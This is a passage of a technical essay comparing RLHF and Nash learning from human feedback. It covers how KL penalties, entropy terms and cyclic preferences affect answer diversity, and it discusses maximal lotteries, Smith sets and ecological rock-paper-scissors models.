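RLHF does not collapse on a perfectly symmetric cycle. If each of three answers beats the next two thirds of the time, every answer wins half its contests on average, and all the fitted rewards are equal. The exponential factors then cancel, and the optimum is the reference policy at every positive τ. If the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, so does the trained policy, which matches the equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors. Without a penalty, every policy has the same expected reward, so the objective favors neither collapse nor variety.

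This changes if the three types of people in the example from Munos and colleagues are slightly unequal in number. Suppose the first type makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and each of the other two makes up 1/3 + ε/2. Answer 1 then wins 1/2 + 3ε/8 of its contests on average, answer 2 wins 1/2 − 3ε/8, and answer 3 wins exactly half. For small ε, the fitted rewards are approximately ε, −ε and 0, so without a penalty, the policy switches from answer 1 to answer 2 when ε goes from positive to negative.

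A penalty removes the sudden switch. In the earlier version of this example, where the three groups contain 30%, 35% and 35% of people, ε is 1/30. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty weight of τ = 0.1, answers 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of about 45%, 23% and 32%. With τ = 0.01, answer 1 has a probability of 96%. Reversing the sign of ε swaps the probabilities of answers 1 and 2. Penalized RLHF therefore also responds gradually to changes in the population, unless the penalty is weak compared with the imbalance. Munos and colleagues' contrast with the equilibrium policy is sharpest for RLHF with no penalty, which few developers would use.

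### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues trace another kind of concentration to the reference policy. In an extreme case, which they call *preference collapse*, the trained model practically disregards minority preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, but the reference policy gives y₂ 99 times as often as y₁. With τ = 1, the trained policy's odds for y₁ are 7/3 × 1/99, so when it gives one of these two answers, it gives y₁ only about 2% of the time. Here the majority's preference has almost vanished. A stronger penalty would lower y₁'s share further by holding the model closer to the reference policy.

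Xiao and colleagues tested whether such lopsided odds occur in practice by drawing two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities under the reference model. One answer was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks as the answer gets longer. If so, the result is weak evidence about how common the ideas in the answers are, because an idea that can be worded in thousands of ways may be common even though each wording is rare.

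Their remedy is to train toward a policy that gives each answer the probability exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)). If people's choices followed the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to more than two options, these would be the shares choosing each answer from the full set. To find a regularizer R(π) with this optimum, they set the derivative of the objective to zero at the desired shares and obtain the differential equation

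π R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

The solution is −log π, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π over the policy's answers is the policy's entropy, so the new objective, *preference matching*, is expected reward plus entropy, with no reference policy and no coefficient to tune.

In the running example, preference matching gives A 35%, B 38% and C 27%, which are the shares implied by the reward model. These shares don't match people's first choices in either of the groups of twenty described earlier, because A was the favorite of 45% of each group.

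Preference matching also made the language model OPT-1.3B produce unreadable answers, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues think this probably happened because nearly all possible token sequences are nonsense and the reward model does not reliably give them low scores. A revised version applies the entropy term only to text that is reasonably probable under the reference policy and uses the KL penalty for the rest.

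The revised method brought Llama-2-7B closer to the reward model's preferences, reducing the divergence between them from 2.23 to 1.57. But the model's measured entropy was lower than under standard RLHF in all nine settings. In the run with a divergence of 1.57, entropy was 0.79 instead of 1.05, and the answers were more than twice as long. If the entropy figures are averages per token, as their size suggests, the entropy of whole answers may still have risen. The experiment does not show whether users would see more variety.

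### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that diversity collapse is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set. When rewards differ and the penalty is weak, the exponential formula concentrates probability on the highest-reward answer. When rewards are equal, as they usually are for correct answers in mathematics, the optimum keeps the answers' relative odds under the reference policy, whatever the value of τ. For example, a correct solution that was a thousand times less likely than another under the reference policy remains so at the optimum.

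When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, τ determines which has more influence. Suppose the reference policy in the running example gives A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. With τ = 0.1, the trained policy still gives A 90% of the time. B overtakes A only when τ falls below about 0.023. The two are equally likely at that value, but finding it requires knowing the rewards and reference probabilities, and it would differ from prompt to prompt.

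GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, so they count the equal-reward case as a failure too. But in that case training keeps the reference policy's variety among good answers instead of removing it, as it does when rewards are unequal. If supervised tuning has already made the reference policy narrow, the optimum is narrow too.

Some researchers blame the kind of penalty for this concentration. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes the standard KL penalty as mode-seeking and argues that the field has neglected the alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues analyze one alternative, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which swaps the two policies. Its optimum is τ · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the running example, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.01, B gets 94% and A gets 5%, compared with 99.9% and 0.1% under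 the usual penalty. The reversed penalty preserves more variety, but the policy still concentrates on B. When answers have equal rewards, the reversed penalty also keeps their odds under the reference policy.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead, in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a quality threshold, and the algorithm takes as its anchor, z, the answer above the threshold that the reference policy gives most often. Every answer y above the threshold then receives the reward

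r(z) + τ · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The bracketed term exactly offsets the reference policy's lower probability for y, so at the optimum all answers above the threshold are equally likely. However, an idea with a thousand acceptable wordings is still a thousand times as likely as an idea with only one.

The gains on open-ended requests were modest. Using prompts from *NoveltyBench*, GX-Chen and colleagues counted the distinct answers in samples of ten from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.88 after training with a standard algorithm. With MARA, it was 4.14 under the usual KL penalty and 4.62 under the reversed one. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the larger improvement is distinguishable from noise. Scores from a separate reward model also rose, but embedding diversity was no higher than with the standard algorithm.

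### Collapse during training

In another experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, training narrowed a model's outputs further than the optimum required. They asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose 1 or 2 at random and gave both numbers the same reward if the format was correct. The optimum keeps the base model's odds between the two numbers, yet all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model favored. The optimum cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because it also favors 1. With MARA, many runs stayed close to an even split.

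Sampling from the current policy can produce this kind of runaway. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which studies image generators, explains that once a policy shifts slightly toward a high-reward region, it samples from that region more often, and training then reinforces the region further. Training also cannot reinforce a rare answer when it is missing from the sample, and an answer with a probability of 2% is missing from about seven in ten batches of 16 answers.

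Training length also affects how concentrated answers become. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) compares reward maximization to replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which fitter types spread through a population. In this model, an answer's probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. After time t, the odds between two answers are the reference odds multiplied by exp(t · (r(y₁) − r(y₂))), which is the RLHF optimum with τ = 1/t. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a penalty, and training ten times as long is equivalent to making the penalty ten times weaker.

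*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure toward collapse, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the policy learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This makes sense for rewards with a natural zero, such as a test score. Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, since adding 5 to all of them changes none of the predicted preferences, but it would make the proportions much more even.

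Researchers disagree about how much of the collapse comes from imperfect optimization. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes a divergence that makes the model concentrate on some probable regions of its target distribution and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that a sufficiently flexible model, fully optimized, would match the whole target. Both can be right because real training runs are finite. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) adds a problem specific to long runs, where accumulated variance gradually degrades the target itself. It also cites work that attributes collapse to clipping and model architecture.

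Simple countermeasures have had mixed results. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an entropy term with a fixed coefficient is not enough to prevent collapse, and that sampling at a higher temperature during training only delays it. But in the Qwen mathematics experiments described earlier, an entropy bonus kept entropy near its starting level.

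### What a new objective could recover

A new objective could, without a game or cyclic preferences, avoid the loss of diversity that comes from turning small reward gaps into enormous odds. In the running example, raising τ from 0.01 to 1 reduces B's share from 99.9% to 38%. But a stronger penalty also makes bad answers more likely. C's share rises to 27%, and C could just as well contain a factual error. Entropy terms create the same trade-off, while MARA avoids some of it by treating answers above and below a threshold differently.

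NLHF's specific advantage is that its equilibrium mixes A, B and C even without a penalty. A reward model reduces the three majorities to a small difference in average win rates, which RLHF then magnifies. To show that cycles increase diversity, an experiment would have to compare NLHF to RLHF at a well-chosen τ, or to RLHF with an entropy term. If NLHF were more diverse only than RLHF with a very weak penalty, that would show only that the penalty was too weak.

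Neither RLHF nor NLHF readily restores variety that supervised tuning has removed. When two answers win equally often against the NLHF policy, a KL penalty keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference policy, just as it does in RLHF when two answers have equal rewards. NLHF also trains on samples from the current policy, so rare answers can disappear from its batches even when the equilibrium includes them.

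## When the equilibrium of a preference game is a mixture

In the running example, 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. RLHF with a weak penalty almost always gives B. NLHF without a penalty gives all three answers, B least often.

### Solving a three-answer cycle

The equilibrium depends on each majority's margin, the number of percentage points above 50. A's margin over B is 10 points, B's over C is 20, and C's over A is 5. An equilibrium policy must have an average margin of at least zero against every rival. We only need to check rivals that always give the same answer, because the margin against a mixed rival is an average of the margins against the answers it mixes.

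Against a rival that always gives A, the policy gains 5 points when it gives C and loses 10 when it gives B, so it breaks even if it gives C twice as often as B. Against a rival that always gives B, it gains 10 points with A and loses 20 with C, so to break even it must give A twice as often as C. The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore in the ratio 4 : 1 : 2, or about 57%, 14% and 29%. This policy also breaks even against a rival that always gives C.

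In any three-answer cycle, each answer's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B has the highest average win rate, which is why RLHF selects it. But B has the lowest equilibrium probability, because the margin between A and C is the smallest of the three.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* gives the same solution in terms of groups of people. Suppose a share α₁ of people rank the answers A > B > C, α₂ rank them B > C > A, and α₃ rank them C > A > B, with no group in the majority. The equilibrium gives A with probability 1 − 2α₃, B with probability 1 − 2α₁, and C with probability 1 − 2α₂. If the shares are 48%, 48% and 4%, A and B are each the favorite of 48% of people, but the policy gives A 92% of the time and B only 4%, so most users would never notice that it is mixed.

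A mixture helps users who can ask again. In a symmetric cycle, where each answer has probability one third, a user sees their favorite within two attempts 56% of the time and within three 70% of the time. In the lopsided example, though, someone whose favorite is B has only a 12% chance of seeing it in three attempts. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* argues that randomness is undesirable in applications that need consistent answers.

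### How the mixture responds to changes in opinion

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, instead of 60%. The equilibrium policy then outputs A 44% of the time, down from 57%, while C rises from 29% to 44% and B falls to 11%. A loses probability because the policy also has to do well against rivals that output A. B now does worse against A, so the policy needs more C, which beats A.

In the example with three types of people from Munos and colleagues, the mixture also changes smoothly with the types' shares. When the shares are 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2, the equilibrium gives answers 1 and 2 a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each and answer 3 a probability of 1/3 − ε. For positive ε, RLHF without a penalty picks answer 1, which is also one of the two most likely answers at equilibrium, so the reversal in the running example does not happen in every case.

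Munos and colleagues consider the near-uniform mixture better aligned with the diversity of preferences, because each type favors one of the answers. But answer 3's probability equals the share of the first type, who have no opinion about answer 3. If that type grows to two thirds of the population, the equilibrium gives answer 3 two thirds of the time and answers 1 and 2 one sixth of the time each. Answers 1 and 2 remain equally likely even though the largest group's only preference is for answer 2 over answer 1.

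The equilibrium also stops changing smoothly when the cycle breaks. In the running example, suppose C's share against A falls to 50.1%. The equilibrium then outputs A about 66% of the time, C 33%, and B almost never. If the share falls to 49.9%, A beats both B and C, and its probability jumps to 100%. C drops from a third of the output to nothing because 0.2% of people changed their minds. So the equilibrium can be as sensitive to small changes in preferences as the unpenalized RLHF policy, but at a different point.

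### When one answer takes everything

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two answers tie, the unpenalized equilibrium is a single answer exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. A Condorcet winner beats every other policy more than half the time, since it ties with itself and wins against every other answer. Without a Condorcet winner, every answer loses to some other answer, so a policy that always gives the same answer can't be an equilibrium. A mixture of exactly two answers can't be one either, because the better of the two would beat the mixture. Every mixed equilibrium therefore contains at least three answers.

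Liu and colleagues combine this result with the earlier one, that a reward can represent the majorities only if they contain no cycle, to distinguish four cases. The table shows the policies with no KL penalty, leaving aside ties between fitted rewards.

| Preferences | RLHF gives | NLHF gives |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry holds | The Condorcet winner | The Condorcet winner |
| No cycle, but Bradley–Terry fails | The answer with the highest fitted reward | The Condorcet winner |
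| A cycle and a Condorcet winner | The answer with the highest fitted reward | The Condorcet winner |
| No Condorcet winner | The answer with the highest fitted reward | A mixture of three or more answers |

NLHF is more diverse only in the last case. In the middle two, it may choose a different answer from RLHF, and arguably a better one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a color. Two rank them red > green > blue, and three rank them blue > red > green. A majority ranks blue first, but RLHF chooses red because red wins seven of its ten individual comparisons and blue wins six. Without green, which nobody ranks first, RLHF would choose blue. NLHF chooses blue with or without green, which is an advantage unrelated to diversity.

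The third case shows why finding cycles in preference data is not enough. Liu and colleagues give this example:

| Share who prefer the row to the column | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 50% | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| Answer 2 | 49% | 50% | 51% | 48% |
| Answer 3 | 54% | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| Answer 4 | 53% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

Answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1. If these were the only answers, the equilibrium would give them probabilities of 17%, 67% and 17%. Adding answer 4 removes all this diversity. It beats each of the others, so it gets all the probability, even though at most 53% of people prefer it to any one of them.

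### The Smith set

Even when no single answer beats all the others, there may be a group whose members each beat every answer outside it. The smallest such group is the *Smith set*. Liu and colleagues prove that if no two answers tie, the answers divide in exactly one way into an ordered series of groups. Each group is either a single answer or a set of answers with a cycle that includes all of them, and every member beats every answer in later groups. The Smith set is the first group, and the equilibrium gives answers only from it.

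If the Smith set has three members, all three have positive probability. A larger Smith set can contain answers that the equilibrium never gives, as in another example from Liu and colleagues:

| Share who prefer the row to the column | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 50% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Answer 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Answer 3 | 67% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
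| Answer 4 | 67% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

Answer 1 beats answer 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, so all four are in the Smith set. The only equilibrium gives answers 1, 2 and 3 a third of the time each. Two thirds of people prefer answer 4 to answer 1, but the equilibrium never gives answer 4, because answer 3 beats it directly and does at least as well as answer 4 against every opponent.

Liu and colleagues note that when wins and losses among many answers are random, a cycle nearly always runs through all the answers. They suggest that NLHF could therefore preserve preferences for every response. But such a cycle only puts every answer in the Smith set, and the equilibrium may use a small part of that set.

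### How many answers a maximal lottery uses

Voting theorists call such mixtures maximal lotteries and have studied how many options they contain. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered them in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984. The definition uses the majority margin M(a, b), the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. A lottery p is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero. Since M(a, b) = 2P(a ≻ b) − 1, this means p wins at least half the time against every other lottery, so p is the unpenalized NLHF equilibrium.

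Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this equivalence for NLHF and recommend maximal lotteries as a target for preference training. They cite a theorem that maximal lotteries are the only randomized voting rule that satisfies a probabilistic version of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. No ordinary voting rule can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. The maximal lottery is nearly always unique, and it is always unique when the number of voters is odd and all of them have strict preferences (*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, 2021).

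These properties do not guarantee variety. In an example from the same paper, 900 voters are split equally among the rankings 1 > 2 > 3, 1 > 3 > 2 and 2 > 3 > 1. The maximal lottery always selects option 1, although a third of the voters rank it last. In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker report computer simulations in which maximal lotteries often did not randomize at all, especially with few options. With up to 21 options, fewer than four had positive probability on average. Lotteries based on the size of each majority, as in NLHF, randomized less than those based only on which option won.

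The simulations concern elections, and a language model can produce far more than 21 answers. A policy still needs only a few answers to come close to equilibrium. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) proves that some lottery over about 1/ε² options, up to a constant factor, has an expected payoff of at least −ε against every rival, however many options there are. In some other games, the number needed grows with the number of options. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) puts the constant at about π/8 when ε is small, which would mean roughly 40 options for ε = 0.1. Forty different answers would be a great improvement for most open-ended requests, but a policy could still leave out millions of other good answers and lose almost nothing on the NLHF objective.

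### How likely a mixture is

The prediction that NLHF will usually give diverse answers rests on Liu and colleagues' probability theorems. They assume that *m* labelers each rank *n* possible answers. In the simplest version, *impartial culture*, each labeler picks a ranking uniformly at random. The more general *Luce model* gives each answer a positive weight. A labeler chooses a first answer with probability proportional to its weight, then a second from those remaining in the same way, and so on. When all weights are equal, this is impartial culture.

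Liu and colleagues prove that for three or more labelers and weights within fixed limits, the chance that no cycle exists shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows. A cycle somewhere is not enough for a mixture, so they also bound the chance of a Condorcet winner. Apart from logarithmic factors, it shrinks in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of labelers, rounded up. For three labelers this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many answers make a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. For an even number of labelers it is 1/n. Previous proofs covered only impartial culture, and extending the result to unequal weights is a considerable mathematical advance. The result even holds when some labelers have arbitrary rankings, as long as those who follow the Luce model are a sufficient majority.

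Cycles are much rarer with few answers. If three labelers rank three answers at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues also drew the population shares of the six possible rankings at random and found cycles about 6% of the time.

The theorem depends on holding the number of labelers fixed while the number of answers grows. In the Luce model, a labeler ranks answer i above answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is an answer's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards equal to log λ. The population as a whole therefore has no cycles unless some weights are equal, and the answer with the greatest weight is its Condorcet winner. By Liu and colleagues' classification, RLHF and NLHF would both give that answer.

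The cycles in the theorem come from sampling a small panel of people from this population. If one answer has twice the weight of another, two thirds of people prefer it. But a majority of a three-person panel will prefer the weaker answer 26% of the time. With thousands of answers, weaker answers win so many contests that some answer probably beats the best one. With a panel of 101 people, the weaker answer would win a given contest less than one time in a thousand.

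If the number of answers is fixed and the panel grows, the majorities come to match the weights and the cycles disappear. The required panel size grows slowly with the number of answers. Suppose at least 55% of the population prefers the best answer to each alternative. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 2,000 labelers are enough to make the best answer the panel's Condorcet winner with 95% probability when there are 1,000 answers, and about 3,400 are enough for a million. Very close weights would require a much larger panel. Exactly equal weights are an exception because chance then decides every contest, however many people vote.

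Liu and colleagues justify their limit by noting that developers have a finite number of labelers, while a model can generate an unlimited number of answers. However, their upper bound on the probability of a Condorcet winner contains the factor (2B/A)^(2m), where m is the number of labelers and the weights lie between A and B. With 100 labelers and B = 2A, this factor is about 10¹²⁰, so the bound is uninformative unless the number of answers is even larger. The real probability may be much lower, and their simulations agree with the predicted rate. But neither the bound nor the rate shows that a large panel would usually lack a Condorcet winner among the answers a model is likely to give.

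Munos and colleagues define the preference function as the choice of a randomly selected person, so it describes the population. If the population follows the Luce model, a mixture that appears only because the panel was small is a sampling error, and another panel would produce a different mixture. Populations that don't follow the Luce model can have real cycles, as the running example does. We can't use the theorem to estimate how common these cycles are, because it assumes a population without cycles, apart from ties.

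### Paraphrases as separate answers

The number of possible texts is enormous, but most of them differ only in wording or make no sense. The Luce model is equivalent to having each labeler give every answer an independent random score and rank the answers by score. A labeler is then as likely to put a joke first and the same joke with one word changed last as to rank two unrelated jokes with the same weights that way. People would probably rank the two versions close together.

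Suppose instead that people compare answers by idea first and consider wording only when the idea is the same. There are three ideas with a thousand wordings each, and each of three labelers ranks the ideas at random, then ranks the wordings of each idea at random. With 3,000 answers, a single wording is unlikely to beat all the others, so Liu and colleagues' criterion would usually count the equilibrium as mixed. But the three ideas form a cycle only 5.6% of the time. Otherwise, one idea beats both of the others, the Smith set contains only wordings of that idea, and users would see the same idea in different words. Adding more wordings makes a Condorcet-winning text less likely but does not change the probability of a Condorcet-winning idea.

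Halpern and colleagues point out that exact copies of an answer do not affect maximal lotteries, but near-copies can, however small the difference. In the running example, if the model can also give A′, a paraphrase of A that does equally well against B and C, and 50.1% of people prefer A′ to A, the equilibrium moves all of A's 57% to A′. If A instead has three paraphrases that beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, each gets 19%, and the equilibrium contains five answers that express only three ideas.

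Paraphrases therefore need not change the balance between ideas, but they can greatly increase the number of answers in a mixture. A developer could avoid this by grouping paraphrases before applying the theorem, so that *n* is the number of ideas. A question about where to go on holiday could have hundreds of ideas, while a yes-or-no question would have two, which is too few for a cycle.

### The equilibrium with a KL penalty

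Developers usually train with a KL penalty, which changes the solution. If the rival's policy is fixed at the equilibrium π\*, the NLHF objective becomes an RLHF problem in which the reward for an answer is its win rate against π\*. The exponential formula from the previous section then gives

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π\*)/τ) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. The policy appears on both sides, so one has to solve for it numerically. In the running example, with a uniform reference policy, the results for A, B and C are:

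| KL coefficient τ | RLHF | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35%, 38%, 27% | 34%, 34%, 32% |
| 0.1 | 33%, 65%, 2% | 44%, 34%, 22% |
| 0.01 | 0.1%, 99.9%, under 0.1% | 58%, 17%, 25% |
| No penalty | 0%, 100%, 0% | 57%, 14%, 29% |

When the penalty is strong, both policies stay close to the reference policy. As the penalty weakens, RLHF concentrates on B and NLHF approaches its equilibrium mixture. The cycle causes only part of this difference.

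A win rate is always between 0 and 1, while a Bradley–Terry reward has no upper or lower limit. The same τ is therefore a stronger restraint in NLHF than in RLHF. Two answers cannot form a cycle, so they show this effect on its own. If a share q of people prefer the first, and the reference policy gives both equally often, the policy's odds of giving the first are

- RLHF: (q / (1 − q))^(1/τ)
- NLHF: exp((q − ½) / τ)

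For a 51% majority and τ = 0.01, RLHF gives the first answer 98% of the time and NLHF gives it 73% of the time. For nearly even majorities, the reward gap is about four times the margin q − ½, so NLHF behaves like RLHF with a penalty four times as strong. The reward gap is a larger multiple of the margin for lopsided majorities because the margin can never exceed one half.

Preferences among the three answers with rewards 0, log 2 and log 9 fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so they contain no cycle. With τ = 0.1, RLHF gives the best answer all but about 0.00003% of the time, while NLHF gives it 94% of the time and the other two 4% and 2%. With τ = 1, the best answer gets 75% under RLHF and 42% under NLHF. An experimenter who used the same τ for both methods would find NLHF more diverse and might wrongly attribute the difference to cyclic preferences.

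*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to separate the two effects. It considers games with payoff Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)), where Ψ transforms the preference share. With Ψ(t) = t, the game is ordinary NLHF. With Ψ(t) = log(t / (1 − t)), the log-odds, the payoff is the difference between two rewards whenever Bradley–Terry holds, so the game has the same solution as RLHF, even with equal KL penalties. This removes the difference in payoff scale, so if the log-odds game and RLHF produce different policies at the same τ, with the same data and perfect optimization, the preferences must depart from Bradley–Terry, though not necessarily by forming a cycle.

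In the running example with τ = 0.1, the log-odds game gives A 58% of the time and B and C 21% each. The effective number of answers is 2.6, compared with 2.1 for RLHF and 2.9 for ordinary NLHF, so about two thirds of NLHF's apparent gain in diversity remains after matching the payoff scale. In practice, the log-odds game's payoffs become infinite when everyone prefers the same answer, and they are very sensitive to errors in estimating lopsided preferences. Comparing RLHF and ordinary NLHF over a range of coefficients would be a less direct control.

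### Which payoffs preserve these properties

Shi and colleagues also determine how much a developer can change the payoff without losing the equilibrium's properties. The conditions below assume no ties, and the last two rows also assume that the transformation is continuous at ½.

| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| If a Condorcet winner exists, the policy always gives it | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t above ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½ |
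| The property above holds, and the policy is mixed if there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½ |
| The policy gives answers only from the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½ |

The condition for a Condorcet winner requires only that each majority's payoff be on the correct side of the payoff for an even split, so Ψ does not have to be increasing. A learned preference function is itself an imperfect transformation of the true preferences, so it can get the percentages quite wrong and still lead to the right winner. This robustness also limits what a developer can do for minorities, because any transformation that meets the condition gives zero probability to an answer that 49% of people prefer to the Condorcet winner.

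The condition for the Smith set requires the two players' payoffs to be symmetric. The plain preference share and its log-odds both satisfy it, as does a payoff that depends only on which answer has the majority, although that payoff is not continuous at ½. This majority payoff makes all the margins equal, so every three-answer cycle has an equilibrium that gives each answer a probability of one third. A developer could use it to make the running example's mixture more even, but the majority on each pair would still determine which answers can appear.

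In practice, a preference network may break the symmetry, because it reads two answers in some order and the probabilities it gives for the two orders may not add up to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in current use do not guarantee this symmetry, so policies trained with them could give answers from outside the Smith set.

Such an error can even create a mixture where there is no cycle. Suppose 53% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the network adds 5 percentage points to its estimate for whichever answer comes first in the input. It then estimates 58% for A when A comes first and 52% for B when B comes first. If the developer's policy always supplies the first answer, and identical answers still tie, the solution gives A only 20% of the time. The output would be more varied than at the correct equilibrium, but most of it would be B, the less popular answer.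 Averaging the network's estimates over both orders removes the problem.

Game-theoretic training has a further limit. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based only on pairwise preferences can make the equilibrium match an arbitrary target distribution.

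## Ecological models of cyclic competition

Ecologists use the same kind of game to study how many species can share a habitat. Their models follow a population over time, so they can show whether a mixture would form and last, and in what proportions.

### Competitive exclusion and frequency dependence

When two species compete for the same resource, the more successful one should eventually drive the other to extinction, which ecologists call *competitive exclusion*. Yet thousands of tree species in the Amazon occupy similar niches (UC Santa Barbara, *Rock-Paper-Scissors Tournaments Explain Ecological Diversity*), and 30 grams of soil from a Norwegian forest held an estimated 20,000 common species of bacteria (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007, *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*).

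RLHF without a penalty works much like competitive exclusion. In the growth model described earlier, each answer has a fixed fitness equal to its reward, so the answer with the highest reward takes over, no matter how common the others are.

In a preference game, an answer's fitness is its win rate against the current mixture of answers, so it depends on which answers are common (*frequency dependence*). With only two answers, however, the mixture changes just as it would under a fixed reward gap. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the log of A's odds rises at a constant rate and B dies out.

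In a cycle, however, a rare answer can recover. In the running example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If A becomes rare, B mostly competes with C and wins. Once B is common, A grows again by beating it.

### Orbits and spirals

The *replicator equation* describes these changes. It gives the rate at which a species' share xᵢ changes, where fᵢ is the species' fitness and f̄ is the average fitness:

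dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

SciVideos' *Evolutionary Game Theory*, a set of course notes, derives a version of it from a simple forest. Whenever a tree dies, two randomly chosen seeds compete for the gap, and a seed of species i beats one of species j with probability Hᵢⱼ. The average fitness is then zero, because every gain for one species is a loss for another, and the equation becomes

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · Σⱼ (Hᵢⱼ − Hⱼᵢ) xⱼ

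Hᵢⱼ and Hⱼᵢ add up to 1, so H has the same form as the preference function. The equation therefore also describes answers that compete for probability.

In rock-paper-scissors, rock's growth rate is the share of scissors minus the share of paper. Suppose the population is 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors. Rock wins as often as it loses, so at first it neither grows nor shrinks. Paper grows at a rate of 0.4 and scissors shrink at the same rate. As paper spreads, rock declines. Scissors then recover because paper is plentiful, and rock recovers after them.

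The three growth rates always add up to zero, which keeps the product of the three shares constant, here at 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. The population therefore repeats the same orbit forever, with each share moving between about 13% and 60%. Over an orbit, the shares average one third each, which is the equilibrium, but the population never settles there. In the running example, if the shares start equal, A varies between 31% and 81% and B between 2% and 39%.

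Other payoffs produce spirals. Suppose a win adds 1 to fitness and a loss subtracts *s*. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) shows that the direction of the spiral depends on the determinant of the payoff matrix, which is 1 − s³. If a loss subtracts less than a win adds, the determinant is positive and the population spirals inward to equal shares. If a loss subtracts more, the population spirals outward until one species at a time has nearly the whole population. A preference game is always on the border between the two, with s = 1, because any percentage point that one answer gains in a contest is one that the other loses.

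On that border, nothing corrects random fluctuations in a finite population, so they gradually push it outward until only one species is left. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) reports that the average time until two of the three species die out is proportional to population size.

The species that replaces its victim most slowly is the most likely to survive, a pattern that ecologists call the "law of the weakest". If the margins in the running example were one-way replacement rates, C would be the most likely to survive, even though A's equilibrium share is twice as large as C's.

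### Longer and longer cycles

In 1975, Robert May and Warren Leonard studied three competing species whose total population can also change. In the notation of Jaramillo, Mrad and Stepien (2023), in *Dynamics of a linearly-perturbed May–Leonard competition model*, the equations are

dm₁/dt = m₁ (1 − m₁ − αm₂ − βm₃)

dm₂/dt = m₂ (1 − βm₁ − m₂ − αm₃)

dm₃/dt = m₃ (1 − αm₁ − βm₂ − m₃)

Each species limits its own growth with a strength of 1 and is limited by its two competitors with strengths α and β. With α = 0.8 and β = 1.5, when species 1 dominates and its population is close to 1, the rare species 3 grows at a rate of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, while species 2 shrinks at a rate of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Eventually species 3 takes over, and species 2 can begin to recover. It recovers at a rate of only 0.2, so it needs 2.5 times as long to come back as it spent declining.

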